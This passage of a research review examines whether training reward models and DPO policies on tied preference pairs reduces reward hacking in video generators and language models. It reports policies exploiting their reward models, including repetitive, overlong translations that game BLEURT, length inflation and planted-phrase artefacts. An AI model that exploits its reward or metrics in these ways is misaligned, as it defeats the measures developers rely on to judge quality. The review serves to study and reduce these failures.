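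To distinguish them, researchers would have to measure quality throughout training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives such measurements for a language model. Under an early training recipe, the model's held-out Elo rating peaked and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. Under the next recipe it levelled off early, and under the final one it rose throughout. A single measurement at the end could not have distinguished the second pattern from a run that was still improving slowly. Lian and colleagues plot reward scores during training for the policies trained on SoliReward and on VideoReward, but they do not plot independently measured quality.

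Comparing proxy scores with video quality at the end of training would also help. The original HunyuanVideo scored 4.56 on SoliReward's reward model, and the policy trained against that reward model scored 5.36. Lian and colleagues do not report how much the win-lose policy's score rose on its own reward model, so we cannot tell whether it gained a lot of reward with little improvement in its videos.

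Training on motion quality raised that policy's motion-quality score from −0.098 to 0.161, but the policy trained on SoliReward with win-tie pairs reached 0.330 without training on that score. The first policy therefore still had room to improve after 500 steps, although the change in clip length and resolution between training and testing could also explain part of its low score. If the other runs had made similarly limited progress on their own rewards, they may have stopped before over-optimisation could do much damage. The benefit of ties would then come from a better training signal rather than from protection late in training.

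The metrics are limited because both are automatic and they agree poorly below first place. Of the four other trained policies with both scores, the one with cross-entropy does best on Human Fidelity, followed by those with lose-tie pairs, motion-quality training and win-lose pairs. On motion quality, the win-lose policy comes first, followed by the motion-quality, cross-entropy and lose-tie policies. These orders would be more alike if both metrics measured the same quality well. The win-tie policy's lead on both is reassuring, but the smaller differences between the other policies deserve little weight.

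The metrics also do not cover the usual symptoms of reward hacking in visual models. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes videos and images with artifacts, oversaturated colours and an increasingly uniform style, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds geometric distortion and a loss of diversity among samples. Human Fidelity would detect some distortions of people, but not that every video had the same lighting or that a prompt for a crowd always produced the same few faces. Lian and colleagues show sample videos from the win-lose and win-tie policies side by side, but they did not have people rate either policy's output. A blind comparison of a few hundred pairs would have been stronger evidence than either metric.

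### High reward variance as a healthy sign

Wu and colleagues treat a wide spread of reward scores late in training as a sign that a policy has resisted hacking. This seems to contradict SoliReward, where the goal is a narrow spread among good videos.

In *RewardDance*, Wu and colleagues ask a vision-language model whether one image is better than a reference image and use the probability of "yes" as the reward. They trained reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters and used them to train image and video generators from ByteDance, tracking the variance of the rewards over windows of 1,000 training iterations. The variance stayed high with the 26-billion-parameter model but shrank early with the smaller ones, which they interpret as mode collapse, where the generator produces uniform, high-scoring output.

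Human evaluators checked whether the images showed the key elements of the prompt. The image generator Seedream 3.0 scored 74.1 without reward training, 74.9 with the smallest reward model and 84.8 with the largest. For text-to-video generation, evaluators compared the trained generator with the original, and the share of "better" verdicts minus the share of "worse" verdicts was 28% with the smallest reward model and 49% with the largest. Because people did the rating, these results are more credible than SoliReward's automatic scores. They do not establish that high variance caused the improvement, because accuracy on preference data from other sources also rose, from 69.1% with the smallest reward model to 80.9% with the largest.

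The two projects also consider different scores. SoliReward's argument is about the scores a reward model gives to good videos, while Wu and colleagues measured the variance of scores for whatever the generator produced, across many prompts and over a long stretch of training. That variance can fall because the outputs have become uniform, because the probability of "yes" is close to its maximum of 1, or because nearly all outputs are good and the reward model correctly scores them alike.

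Suppose a tie-trained reward model gives every failing video 0 and every passing video 3. The variance of the scores is 2.25 when the policy passes 50% of the time, 0.81 at 90%, and 0.09 at 99%. The policy would seem to have collapsed by Wu and colleagues' indicator, even if the passing videos were as varied as ever. Low reward variance is therefore an ambiguous sign of collapse when the reward model was trained on ties, and developers who use such models should measure output diversity directly.

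*Beam Model Technical Report* reports that scores for single responses used only about a quarter of the reward range within each group. A reward based on the raw strength of a pairwise preference was nearly maximal even when the difference in quality was marginal or nonexistent. Beam's developers chose plain pairwise verdicts instead. Win-tie pairs address the exaggerated rewards but could narrow the range of scores further.

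The training algorithm also matters. Wu and colleagues used reward feedback learning (ReFL), which adjusts the generator by following the slope of the reward score with respect to the generated image. Unlike GRPO, ReFL does not divide by a group's standard deviation, so a flatter score among good outputs would directly weaken the push towards spurious features. Win-tie pairs might therefore help more under ReFL. But ties make scores equal only at the images or videos in the training data, and ReFL can follow steep slopes between them. Wu and colleagues did not train on ties, so their experiments do not test whether win-tie pairs help more under ReFL.

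### Ties did not prevent a shortcut in *Reward Lightning*

*Reward Lightning*, also from Tencent, combines ties with ReFL. Its developers needed a reward model for fast video generators that produce a clip in one to four steps, so they collected 64,390 pairs of videos and trained the model with the three-outcome loss. Annotators rated each video from 1 to 3 on three dimensions, and a pair counted as a tie if the two videos' weighted totals differed by at most 1. The developers kept a pair only if at least one video was acceptable or better on every dimension, which excludes ties between two poor videos, as Lian and colleagues advise.

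Even so, the reward model learned shortcuts. In 12,000 of the pairs, a real video was compared with a generated one and always won. The reward model could tell the two apart by superficial traits, and training kept widening the gap between their scores. According to *Reward Lightning*, this made the model less sensitive to small differences between two generated videos.

The remedy was to limit the score difference in easy pairs. During training, the developers kept a running average μ of the score difference in difficult pairs, where both videos came from the same generator. For an easy pair with a difference of Δ, the loss became

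$$-\log\sigma\big(\min(\Delta,\,\mu)\big),$$

so the pair stopped influencing the model once its difference exceeded μ. Clipping raised accuracy on a public test set from 62.15% to 72.24%, and the quality score of the generator trained on the reward model rose from 90.76 to 95.34 on an image-to-video benchmark.

The theory of Moya and colleagues may explain why ties did not help. Since a real video never tied with a generated one, the traits that separate them hardly varied within ties, and the tie term had almost no effect on the weights of those traits. SoliReward could have the same weakness if some trait appears in nearly all passing videos and hardly any failing ones. Clipping works without ties that vary in these traits, because it limits how much the model can gain from any trait in an easy pair.

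*Reward Lightning* has no reward model trained without ties for comparison, so it neither confirms nor refutes SoliReward's result. It does show that a reward model trained on ties can be used to train a good generator, and that ties alone may leave strong shortcuts in place.

Lian and colleagues first posted their paper on 17 December 2025 and later published it at CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference. No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison with and without win-tie pairs on an image or video generator. Another group could do so without 250,000 annotated videos. It could build win-tie pairs from any dataset with pass-or-fail verdicts, train several policies per reward model with different random seeds, and have people compare the output at regular intervals.

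## Language models trained against tie-augmented reward models

A limited search found no study that trained a language model by PPO or GRPO against a reward model trained partly on ties, while independently measuring the quality of the language model's answers during training. Such a study would be the closest text equivalent of SoliReward's video experiment. Researchers have instead used these reward models to pick the best of several answers, or to choose pairs for training a policy by DPO. The main study, *RRM* (for "robust reward model"; Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, published at ICLR 2025), tests how removing the tied pairs affects the policy.

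### Answers to the wrong prompt

In ordinary preference data, both responses address the prompt, so a reward model can often predict the winner without using the prompt. If the winner is the longer response in 80% of comparisons, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting words.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues describe the problem with a causal diagram. The prompt and the two responses determine a contextual signal, which is how much better one response serves this prompt than the other. The responses alone determine an artefact, which covers length, formatting and stock phrases. The contextual signal affects the preference label. The artefact may also affect the label, but a good reward model's scores should not depend on it. When the signal and the artefact always rise and fall together, we cannot tell from preference data whether the artefact affects the label, because diagrams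 with and without that effect fit the data equally well.

To separate the two, the researchers pair responses across prompts. For each prompt they take its own winner and loser, plus the winners and losers of two other prompts chosen at random. These six responses form 15 pairs:

- One pair is the original comparison and keeps its label.
- Eight pairs match a response to this prompt with a response to another prompt. The on-topic response wins, even if it lost its original comparison.
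- Six pairs contain only responses to other prompts. These are the neutral pairs, and each gets a tie label with a target of 0.5.

If the prompt asks for a pancake recipe, for example, a long answer about tax law and a short one about volcanoes are equally useless, so they tie.

Neutral pairs are therefore lose-tie pairs, which Lian and colleagues avoided because one failing video can be much worse than another. Their objection is weaker here because an answer to a different question is nearly always worthless. Safety is an exception, and Liu, Xiong and colleagues warn that a tie between a safe and an unsafe off-topic response could make the reward model insensitive to safety. They suggest filtering the new pairs with a separate safety model.

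They also claim that training on the enlarged dataset removes the arrow from the artefact to the label. Their proof considers only the new pairs, but the data still contains the original comparisons, with their longer winners. A reward model could also fit all the new labels and keep its bias towards length. Suppose it gives every off-topic response a score of zero and every on-topic response a positive score that grows with length. It would label all 14 new pairs for each prompt correctly, but still score the longer of two on-topic responses higher. Neutral pairs help only if they reduce the effect of length on the scores of all responses, including on-topic ones.

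### Which new pairs survive

The original data contained about 700,000 comparisons from eight public sources. Where scores were available, its compilers had deleted comparisons between responses with similar scores, which removed many natural near-ties. Adding 14 new pairs for each comparison would have produced 9.8 million pairs, most of them too easy for the model to learn anything from.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reward model first and ran it on a random half of the new pairs. They kept a pair only if the predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. For a neutral pair, this meant the model had to give one response a winning probability of at least 70%, which corresponds to a margin of 0.85. The later rule of selecting the ties with the largest margins is similar. The final training set had 2.4 million pairs, including the original comparisons,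 so they kept about 1.7 million new pairs, roughly a third of those checked. Moya, Matlia and colleagues point out that this still adds a lot of training computation.

The filter also changed the balance of lengths. Before filtering, an on-topic winner was equally likely to be longer or shorter than its off-topic opponent, because both came from the same pool of responses. A reward model that favors longer responses is most confident in ranking a pair correctly when the winner is longer, so the filter would remove more of those pairs. In the pairs that remained, short on-topic answers would then beat long off-topic ones more often than the reverse. This fits the reported lengths, since about 60% of winners were longer than their opponents in the original data, whereas winners were slightly shorter on average in the final data.

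Many of the new win-lose pairs thus work like targeted preferences, in which the better response has less of the spurious feature. These pairs may reduce length bias even without ties.

### Shorter answers, with or without the ties

The researchers trained both reward models from Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google model from 2024. Each takes a prompt and two responses as input and outputs the probability that the first response is better. Because neither model scores responses individually, the study cannot show whether training on ties makes the scores of good responses more even.

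Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest gain was on difficult chat prompts, from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

The researchers then used the reward models to pick the best of 8 or 64 answers (best-of-n sampling) and to select training data for DPO. For DPO, Gemma-2-9b-it wrote five answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained the policy on the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest. AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark, measured how often the resulting answers beat those of GPT-4. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

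| Reward model | Use | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best of 8 | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| RRM | Best of 8 | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | Best of 64 | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| RRM | Best of 64 | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| RRM without neutral pairs | DPO | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |
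| RRM | DPO | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

With DPO, the length-controlled win rate rose by 19 points but the raw win rate by only 2. The main change was that the answers became 29% shorter while the judge still preferred them about as often. The researchers also tested ODIN, an earlier method that separates a length score from a quality score and uses no ties. The policy trained with ODIN reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.3%, so correcting for length alone achieved most of the improvement.

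Neutral pairs contributed very little. Without them, the policy kept 96% of the gain in length-controlled win rate, and its answers were just as short. On MT-Bench, which grades two-turn conversations on a scale up to 10, the policy scored 8.44 without neutral pairs and 8.31 with them, compared with 7.27 for the policy trained against the ordinary reward model. The small differences between training with and without neutral pairs could easily be random. The improvement in *RRM* therefore comes almost entirely from the new win-lose pairs, and the study is weak evidence for training on ties.

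The result does not rule out a benefit from win-tie pairs. The neutral pairs in *RRM* tie two off-topic responses, whereas SoliReward ties two good ones, and the policy mainly produces responses that answer the prompt. The new win-lose pairs may also have left little length bias for the ties to correct.

### A planted phrase

Liu, Xiong and colleagues also tested an artefact that they introduced themselves, by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the winning responses. They trained both kinds of reward model on the altered data. They then generated new answers, added the phrase to a random 5% to 50% of them, and used each reward model to pick the best of 8 or 64.

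Selection can greatly amplify a small preference for such a phrase. If 5% of answers contain it, an indifferent reward model picks an answer with the phrase 5% of the time. A reward model that always prefers the phrase picks one whenever the sample contains at least one, which happens in

$$1-(1-0.05)^n$$

of cases, or 34% for 8 answers and 96% for 64.

RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model. A second test, with both emojis and bold text planted in the training data, gave the same result when the artefact was an emoji. These tests show that the full method reduces reliance on artefacts that nobody told the model to ignore. Neither test included a version of the method without neutral pairs, so they don't show how much the ties contributed.

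### Crome and its neutral pairs

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combined ties with more targeted win-lose pairs. Its method, Crome, uses a large language model to identify which attributes matter for a given question, such as accuracy or clarity, and then to rewrite answers so that one attribute is better or worse. Crome labels the better version as the winner.

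Such rewrites can introduce a new spurious correlation, because answers with more accurate detail are often longer. Crome counters this with neutral pairs, which place two answers under an unrelated question, as in *RRM*. In one example, two summaries of a seventeenth-century comedy appear under a question about computer cables. Crome uses the soft-label loss and gives each tie the same weight as a win-lose pair.

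With Gemma-2-9B-IT as the base model and ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, Crome reached 85.5% on RewardBench, compared with 83.5% for RRM and 79.1% for a reward model without added pairs. On reWordBench, which alters test questions and answers without changing their meaning, the figures were 69.8%, 65.7% and 61.5%. All three were about 74% to 75% accurate on data similar to the training set.

Srivastava and colleagues also varied the type of neutral pair. In one alternative, they rewrote the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping its own style. In another, they paired an answer with its own paraphrase. When the original answers are good, these pairs are close to win-tie pairs. Every version with neutral pairs was more accurate than a version with only the attribute rewrites. Ties between off-topic answers worked best on RewardBench, while ties between answers with matched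 content worked best on reWordBench.

Unlike the policy results in *RRM*, this comparison shows a clear benefit from ties. The two findings are compatible because RRM's win-lose pairs already counteract length bias, whereas Crome's rewrites may strengthen it and so leave more for the ties to correct. But Srivastava and colleagues tested the versions only for reward-model accuracy, and a more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy.

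### What happens as selection gets stronger

The researchers tested the complete Crome method using best-of-n sampling with up to 32 answers. GPT-4 compared the answer Crome picked with the one the ordinary reward model picked. With 4 answers, Crome won 28.1% of comparisons and lost 13.9%. With 32, it won 44.8% and lost 21.9%.

They take the growing lead as a sign that Crome handles the rare flaws that appear in large samples better. But the share of comparisons that tied fell from 58% to 33% over the same range, probably because two reward models seldom pick the same answer from a large sample. Crome won 67% of the decided comparisons with both 4 and 32 answers, so its advantage in decided comparisons did not grow as selection became stronger.

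A safety test is more informative because it measures harm directly. The researchers used WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, to record how often the chosen answer complied with a harmful request.

| Answers to choose from | Ordinary reward model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 4 | 36.1% | 35.9% | 34.6% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 16 | 39.3% | 39.3% | 36.7% |
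| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

Under all three reward models, stronger selection made the answers less safe. This resembles over-optimisation, although the test covers only one aspect of quality. The rate of unsafe answers rose by 9.4 points with the ordinary reward model and by 7.2 with Crome. Selecting with Crome did not lead to many more refusals of harmless requests.

Ties are unlikely to explain the difference. RRM also trains on ties between off-topic answers, yet its rate rose by 9.2 points, almost as much as the ordinary model's. Srivastava and colleagues credit Crome's attribute rewrites, which mark the boundary between harmful and harmless content more precisely.

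In the ICLR 2026 version, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) also trained policies by DPO and report substantially higher win rates with Crome than with the baseline reward models. Crome adds both rewrites and ties, so this comparison measures their combined effect.

### Pairs that differ only in length

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) created pairs of answers that could have served as ties, but did not train on ties. The study started with 50,000 comparisons in which the longer answer had won, and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the answers. Some rewrites kept the content and changed the length, for example by adding filler or removing repetition. Others kept the length and changed the content, for example by removing details.

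When a reward model preferred a long answer A to a shorter answer B, the researchers shortened A to the length of B without changing its meaning. If the reward model then preferred B to the shortened A, it had probably preferred A for its length. In 47% of comparisons, more than half of such rewrites reversed the preference, and the researchers classified these comparisons as length-biased.

All of the roughly 412,000 pairs that Kim and colleagues trained on were win-lose pairs. They paired A′ with B, with B as the winner, and A with a version of the same length but poorer content, with A as the winner. They did not train on A against A′, which would make a natural tie because the two have the same content at different lengths. The label for A′ against B depends on the reward model's own comparison at equal length, so a mistake about content could enter the new training data.

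They then used PPO to train small policies from OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model based on the first Llama generation, and compared the policies' answers with those of Llama 2 7B Chat. The results therefore come from systems far weaker than today's.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 17.0% | 25.7% | 2,061 |
| PPO with the original reward model | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
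| PPO with ODIN | 12.2% | 11.3% | 1,026 |
| PPO with the retrained reward model | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |

Training against the retrained reward model nearly halved the length of the answers and improved both win rates. Short answers alone were not enough to improve the win rates, since ODIN's policy gave even shorter answers and did worse than before PPO.

The reward models themselves were poor. On comparisons where people preferred a much shorter answer, retraining raised accuracy from 25% to 49%, which is about chance. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 49% to 51%. Retraining evidently removed a strong bias towards length, but these tests show little improvement in judging content. The better policy suggests that removing a harmful bias can matter more than benchmark accuracy, but it is not evidence for or against using ties to remove one.

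### Why reinforcement learning is a harder test

Best-of-n sampling puts limited pressure on a reward model because a fixed policy writes all the answers. Selection can raise the probability of any answer by at most a factor of $n$, and the KL divergence from the original policy is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence from the original policy of about 1.2 nats for 8 answers and 3.2 nats for 64. Suppose the reward model greatly overrates a kind of answer that the policy writes once in 10,000 attempts. A sample of 64 contains such an answer only about 0.6% of the time, so the flaw would hardly affect best-of-64 results. Under PPO or GRPO, sampling one such answer can make similar answers more likely, and they can become common after many updates.

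The DPO experiments in *RRM* are limited in a different way, because the reward model judged only answers from the starting policy. The policy then trained on these fixed pairs for at most two passes. DPO can also over-optimise, but here the reward model never scored the new kinds of answers that the policy learned to write. As with SoliReward, a final score cannot show whether quality had already peaked. These experiments therefore test whether a policy learns the wrong things early in training because the reward model favours common features such as length.

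Longer training can make the same bias much more visible. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with standard GRPO and found that the average answer length on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Length rose throughout training. With a modified reward that discouraged unnecessary length, the average stayed at 1,178 tokens while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. This fix was applied during policy training, so the result does not show whether training the reward model on ties would have prevented the growth.

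Other projects have tested less biased reward models in policy training. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) lowers the correlation between score and length from 0.53 to 0.47, then uses the reward model for PPO. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates features that should affect the reward from those that should not. It also tracks the policy's win rate against the initial policy during training, a kind of measurement missing from the studies of ties.

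Researchers could run a direct test with the existing rewrites from Kim and colleagues. They could train one reward model with ties between good answers and their shorter or longer versions, and another with the same number of additional win-lose pairs. They could then use GRPO to train a policy against each reward model and compare the policies throughout training, as in the test suggested for video generators.

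## Training the policy directly on tied pairs

In DPO the policy serves as the reward model, so developers who want to use ties must include them in the policy's training data. Two responses have equal scores when training has changed both their probabilities by the same factor relative to the reference model.

The most detailed study is *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, which Jinghong Chen, Guangyu Yang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025. They found that ordinary DPO produced worse policies when they added ties to the training data. This seems to contradict Moya and colleagues, who added ties with randomly chosen winners to ordinary DPO and saw almost no loss of accuracy on data like the training set.

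### Ties in the DPO loss

Chen and colleagues keep DPO's score and change only the rule that turns a margin into probabilities, replacing Bradley-Terry with Rao-Kupper or Davidson. Training then raises the winning probability for a win-lose pair and the tie probability for a tied pair.

Ordinary DPO needs a winner in every pair. If a developer records a tie between responses A and B as a win for A, the loss pushes A's score up with a gradient of 0.5 when the two scores are equal. With the pair labeled as a tie, both three-outcome losses have a gradient of zero when the scores are equal.

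Ties should also hold the policy closer to the reference model. Let γ be the true probability that people prefer A to B. A policy that fits these preferences perfectly satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If 90% of people prefer A and β is 0.5, training should multiply the ratio of A's probability to B's by 81. For a tie, γ is 0.5 and the ratio should not change. If the reference model writes A ten times as often as B, the ideal policy does too. Chen and colleagues suggest that this constraint explains the lower KL divergence they observed. But the equation fixes only the ratio, so the probabilities of both responses could still rise or fall together, and the explanation remains unproven.

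### Results in translation and summarisation

For translation, the researchers sampled 32 translations of each sentence from BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual language model, and scored them with BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference. The best and worst translations formed a win-lose pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tie, whether both were good or both were bad. Half of the training pairs were ties. In runs with ordinary DPO, the translation with the slightly higher score in each tied pair counted as the winner.

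For summarisation, they used human comparisons of summaries from the TL;DR dataset, which did not mark ties. They first trained Pythia-2.8B on all the comparisons with DPO. For each prompt, they then treated the pair with the minimal margin under this model as a tie, which made about 15% of the pairs ties. It is unclear whether "minimal" ignores the sign of the margin. If it doesn't, some of these pairs are ones where the model scored the summary the annotators rejected higher, rather than scoring the two about equally.

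A smaller β allows a policy to move further from the reference model, so the researchers trained each version with many values of β. The table shows each version's best result and the KL divergence for that run. Where several runs shared the best score, it shows the one with the lowest KL. It leaves out one Chinese–English run, trained without ties at β = 0.1, because the policy exploited BLEURT.

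| Training | Chinese–English, BLEURT | KL | French–English, BLEURT | KL | Summaries, win rate | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 61.6 | 0 | 74.8 | 0 | 37.5% | 0 |
| Ordinary DPO, win-lose pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 | 76.5 | 10.7 | 71.5% | 57.1 |
| Ordinary DPO, with ties | 66.6 | 18.2 | 76.4 | 8.5 | 69.5% | 70.7 |
| Rao-Kupper, with ties | 67.1 | 11.7 | 76.6 | 13.3 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
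| Davidson, with ties | 67.1 | 13.3 | 76.6 | 10.3 | 71.5% | 54.1 |

Ties hurt ordinary DPO only slightly. In Chinese–English translation, they reduced its gain from 5.5 points to 5.0, and in French–English they reduced it by only 0.1. The summary win rates come from 256 comparisons with human-written summaries, judged by the reward model PairRM, so each has a standard error of about 3 points, which is larger than the 2-point drop.

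In Chinese–English translation, the three-outcome losses matched the quality of ordinary DPO without ties at less than half the KL divergence. The gap might shrink with further tuning, because KL was still falling at 1.55, the highest β the researchers tried without ties. The three-outcome losses had no clear advantage in French–English translation. In summarization, they did better at moderate KL. With a divergence between 10 and 13, their policies won 67% to 68% of comparisons, against 64% for ordinary DPO without ties.

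In the final version, Chen and colleagues also report gains over ordinary DPO in mathematical reasoning and in another translation test. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they took eight solutions per problem and, when all eight were correct, labelled two random ones as a tie. These are genuine win-tie pairs, like SoliReward's, and they attribute the gain to the policy giving up fewer of its correct answers. In the translation test, they treated two translations as tied when different quality metrics ranked them in opposite orders. Such ties might discourage features that raise the score on only one metric.

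### Ties without a labelled winner

Ordinary DPO and the Davidson version differ less than they seem to. The identity that Szczecinski and Djebbi used for draws in chess also applies to DPO. With ν = 1, the value Chen and colleagues chose, the Davidson loss at 2β is exactly twice the ordinary DPO loss at β with soft labels of 0.5 for ties, apart from a constant. Doubling the loss should make little difference to their training, because their optimiser, RMSProp, scales each update by the recent size of the gradients. The Davidson runs therefore show what happens when ordinary DPO uses soft labels, although Chen and colleagues do not present them this way.

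The next table lines up their Chinese–English results this way, with the Davidson runs in the last column at twice the β in the first column. Each cell gives the BLEURT score, with the KL divergence in brackets.

| β | Win-lose pairs only | Ties with a labelled winner | Ties with soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.7 (174) | 66.0 (51) | 66.6 (43) |
| 0.2 | 66.2 (68) | 66.6 (36) | 67.1 (17) |
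| 0.3 | 66.4 (63) | 66.6 (26) | 66.9 (27) |
| 0.4 | 66.4 (56) | 66.6 (18) | 67.1 (13) |
| 0.5 | 66.5 (51) | 66.4 (15) | 67.0 (10) |

Soft labels gave better translations than labelled winners in every row. In every row except the first, where the policy trained without ties exploited BLEURT, soft labels also beat training without ties, with 57% to 80% less KL divergence. They did not raise the best achievable score, since ordinary DPO without ties also reached 67.1 at a higher β.

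Three summarisation settings allow the same comparison. The soft-label versions had win rates 1, 8 and 9 points higher than the versions with labelled winners, but in the last two cases they had also moved further from the reference model. The study ran each setting only once, with the same random seed, so the individual differences are weak evidence. Still, the pattern suggests that the harm came from labelling a winner rather than from the ties themselves.

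The scores from one matched comparison on new Chinese–English pairs support this. With labelled winners, the standard deviation of the tied margins was 1.4 times the average margin between winners and losers, compared with 1.0 without ties and 0.5 with soft labels. Labelled winners made all the margins smaller, but did not bring tied responses closer together relative to the gap between good and bad ones.

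### Ties in chat data

*TODO*, by Yuxiang Guo, Lu Yin and colleagues (ICLR 2025), tests direct training on tied pairs using general chat data. The method, also called TODO, uses the Rao-Kupper probabilities in DPO, as one of Chen and colleagues' versions does. Guo and colleagues set the threshold α to 0.5, which gives two equally good responses a 24% chance of a tie, and found that results changed little for values between 0.1 and 0.8.

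They trained versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, of which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties. A pair was a tie if GPT-4 had given both responses the same quality score. In one example, two short answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois both scored 8.5 and differed only in wording and format, yet a widely used version of the dataset lists one as the winner.

Guo and colleagues report that TODO predicted preferences more accurately than DPO on 1,500 new win-lose pairs from UltraFeedback and on RewardBench. TODO also did better on MT-Bench and on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. For the preference tests, they counted a prediction as correct only if a win for the better response was the most likely of the three outcomes. With α = 0.5, a tie is never the most likely outcome, so the test only checks which response scores higher and does not handicap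 TODO.

TODO also outperformed DPO on data without ties. On such data, the two losses differ only in TODO's threshold, which requires a larger reward margin between the preferred and rejected responses, so part of TODO's advantage comes from that margin and not from ties. Comparing TODO trained with and without ties would isolate the contribution of ties better than comparing TODO with DPO.

The same applies to its claimed robustness to noisy labels, which Guo and colleagues connect to the threshold. If the policy ranks two pairs correctly with a margin of 2, but one of them is mislabelled, raising α from 0 to 0.5 increases the correctly labelled pair's gradient from 0.12 to 0.18 and the mislabelled pair's from 0.88 to 0.92. The correct label gains influence relative to the wrong one even without tied pairs in the training data.

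In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu also fine-tuned policies with DPO, using preference data in which language models had marked the ties. They report that the three-outcome loss clearly outperformed Bradley-Terry. As with TODO, the loss on win-lose pairs changed along with the treatment of ties, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from each change.

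### Why random labels did little harm elsewhere

Moya and colleagues used ordinary DPO and chose the winner of each tie by coin flip, while Chen and colleagues always chose the response with the slightly higher score. The evidence suggests that this difference doesn't explain their conflicting results. In the Chinese–English runs, ordinary DPO barely raised the margins of the labelled winners in the ties, so those labels were about as unpredictable for the policy as coin flips.

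Chen and colleagues also reversed the winner in every tied summary pair. The policy's win rate rose from 58.6% to 60.9%, a difference well within sampling error. Both rates were below the 63.7% that ordinary DPO reached without ties at the same β. This is one test on one task, but it suggests that it mattered little which summary in a tied pair was labeled the winner.

Naming a winner for a tied pair adds noise, even when a coin flip picks the winner, and this noise probably mattered more. Translation training used only four pairs per update, so the errors had little chance to cancel within an update. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post on the theory of Moya and colleagues, recommends either picking the winner by coin flip or entering each tie twice, once with each response as the winner. If both copies are in the same update, the noise disappears.

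Differences in measurement may explain more of the conflict. Moya and colleagues checked which of two given responses had the higher score, whereas Chen and colleagues had the policy write new text. Halving every margin would leave ranking accuracy unchanged, but the policy would have moved only half as far towards better responses on a logarithmic scale. Adding ties to ordinary DPO reduced the average margin on new win-lose translation pairs from 8.2 to 2.4 at β = 0.1. A model can therefore rank responses as well as before and still write worse ones. No study has measured both ranking accuracy and the quality of new text on the same policies with and without randomly labelled ties.

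The informative ties in the hotel experiment were also designed to contrast the spurious details. Chen and colleagues selected ties for their similar scores, not for any such contrast, and their standard test sets did not measure what happens when a spurious correlation changes. They may therefore have seen the drawbacks of ties but not the main benefit.

The share of ties is a weaker explanation. It was 50% in translation, 30% in the hotel experiment and only about 15% in summarisation, where ordinary DPO also did worse with ties at most settings. Chen and colleagues did not vary the share within a task. The hotel task may have been easier because the same few attributes appeared in every pair, so the random labels could average out across many pairs.

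### Lower KL and reward hacking

The Chinese–English runs at β = 0.1 bear directly on reward hacking. Without ties, the policy got the highest BLEURT score of all by writing bad translations, which were repetitive and three times as long as the references. Its score on COMET, another learned metric, fell from 77.9 before training to 70.2. With ties, ordinary DPO produced translations only 1.16 times as long as the references, and the COMET score rose to 80.0.

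BLEURT had also chosen the ties, so they contained no information about its blind spot. They probably helped by keeping the policy closer to the reference model, since KL fell from 174 to 51. Raising β to 0.2 without ties also stopped the repetition, and COMET reached 80.8, so in this case a developer could have got the same protection by adjusting β alone.

A policy can stay near its reference model and still learn to exploit a metric, as Chen and colleagues' French–English results show. At β = 1.2, ordinary DPO without ties and the Rao-Kupper version with ties both had a KL divergence of 11.8. The translations from ordinary DPO were about as long as the references and had a COMET score of 86.5. Those from the Rao-Kupper version were 1.57 times as long and scored 84.8, below the untrained model's 85.4, which meets the researchers' own description of reward hacking. This is a counterexample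 to their conclusion that a large KL divergence is a good indicator of reward hacking. The French–English training set was very small, however, so the result may be a quirk of one run.

A low KL divergence can also mean that the policy has learned less. In summarisation at β = 0.1, adding ties to ordinary DPO reduced KL from 26.8 to 17.2 and the win rate from 62.5% to 57.4%. Lower KL is a benefit only when quality is maintained, as it was with the three-outcome losses in Chinese–English translation.

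In principle, the same restraint should apply in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because the optimal policy there also keeps equally scored responses in the same proportions as the reference model. Without the penalty, as in many GRPO runs, the training objective doesn't require the policy to keep those proportions.

The policies learned from a fixed set of responses, as in the DPO experiments of *RRM*. These studies therefore cannot show whether ties protect against flaws that a policy finds only when it generates new kinds of responses and a separate reward model scores them.
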